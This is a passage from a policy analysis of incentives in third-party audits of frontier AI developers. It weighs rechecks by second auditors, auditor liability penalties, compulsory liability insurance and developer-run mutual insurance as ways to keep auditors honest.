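The second auditor may exaggerate a rival's mistakes to win the client, or overlook them because the rival may recheck the second auditor's work next year. Barring the second auditor from taking over the audit would deal with the first problem, and having government staff do the recheck would deal with both. Any recheck would also require developers to show sensitive records to more outsiders.

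Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary could order repeat assessments but would not have to order them at random or from a different IVO. This power would not cover the yearly compliance audits.

#### Auditor liability

Lawmakers could increase the auditor's loss from discovery by making it liable for careless work. If the auditor in the example also had to pay damages of ten times its $1.28 million fee, its total loss would rise from $6 million to $18.8 million. Even with a 5 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss would then be $940,000, enough to make an honest audit more profitable than a dishonest one.

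Unlimited liability would add little to this. A firm of 40 people cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the risk of liability could keep small auditors out of the market, as it has in financial auditing. It would also be hard to prove that an overlooked approval caused a catastrophe. A fixed penalty for a careless audit, whether or not harm followed, would remove the need for that proof. The auditor's insurance should not cover the whole penalty, or the penalty would have little effect.

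The House bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins, so outsiders who relied on a bad audit would need another legal basis to sue.

#### Compulsory insurance

An essay in AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer puts its own money at risk, so it has a reason to investigate the developer before selling a policy and to demand better safeguards. If the insurer hired the auditor, the auditor would want to satisfy the insurer instead of the developer.

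The institute (LawAI) supports this argument with an example from fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from protecting every house.

Insurers may struggle to do this for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist, so they cannot tell which customers are most dangerous or which will take more risks once insured. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

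The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Insurers will eventually have data on such mistakes, because they are far more common than catastrophes, but they have almost none for pricing a catastrophe. If one insurer puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100, the first expects to pay $1 million a year and the second $10 million. The developer will probably buy from the first. If the first is wrong, it could still collect premiums for decades before anyone finds out, so developers could shop for lenient insurers as they might for lenient auditors.

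A limit on the policy's payout would weaken the insurer's incentive further. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard saves society an expected $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer saves only an expected $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to demand the safeguard.

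Insurance could still increase demand for audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) says insurers and investors could force developers to accept audits. It also lists the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a market where insurers require audits, among the funders of Brundage's organisation. But a later Fortune article (2026) argues that independent verification would make an insurance market possible, which suggests that audits need to come first. A compliance audit could confirm that a developer's controls exist, but an insurer would also want to know whether they are adequate.

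Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies share liability for catastrophes, which would give them a reason to monitor their competitors and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. If the insurer appointed the auditors, no developer could dismiss one for reporting a problem. But the members would have to protect their secrets from one another, and they might agree on a standard low enough for all of them to pass.
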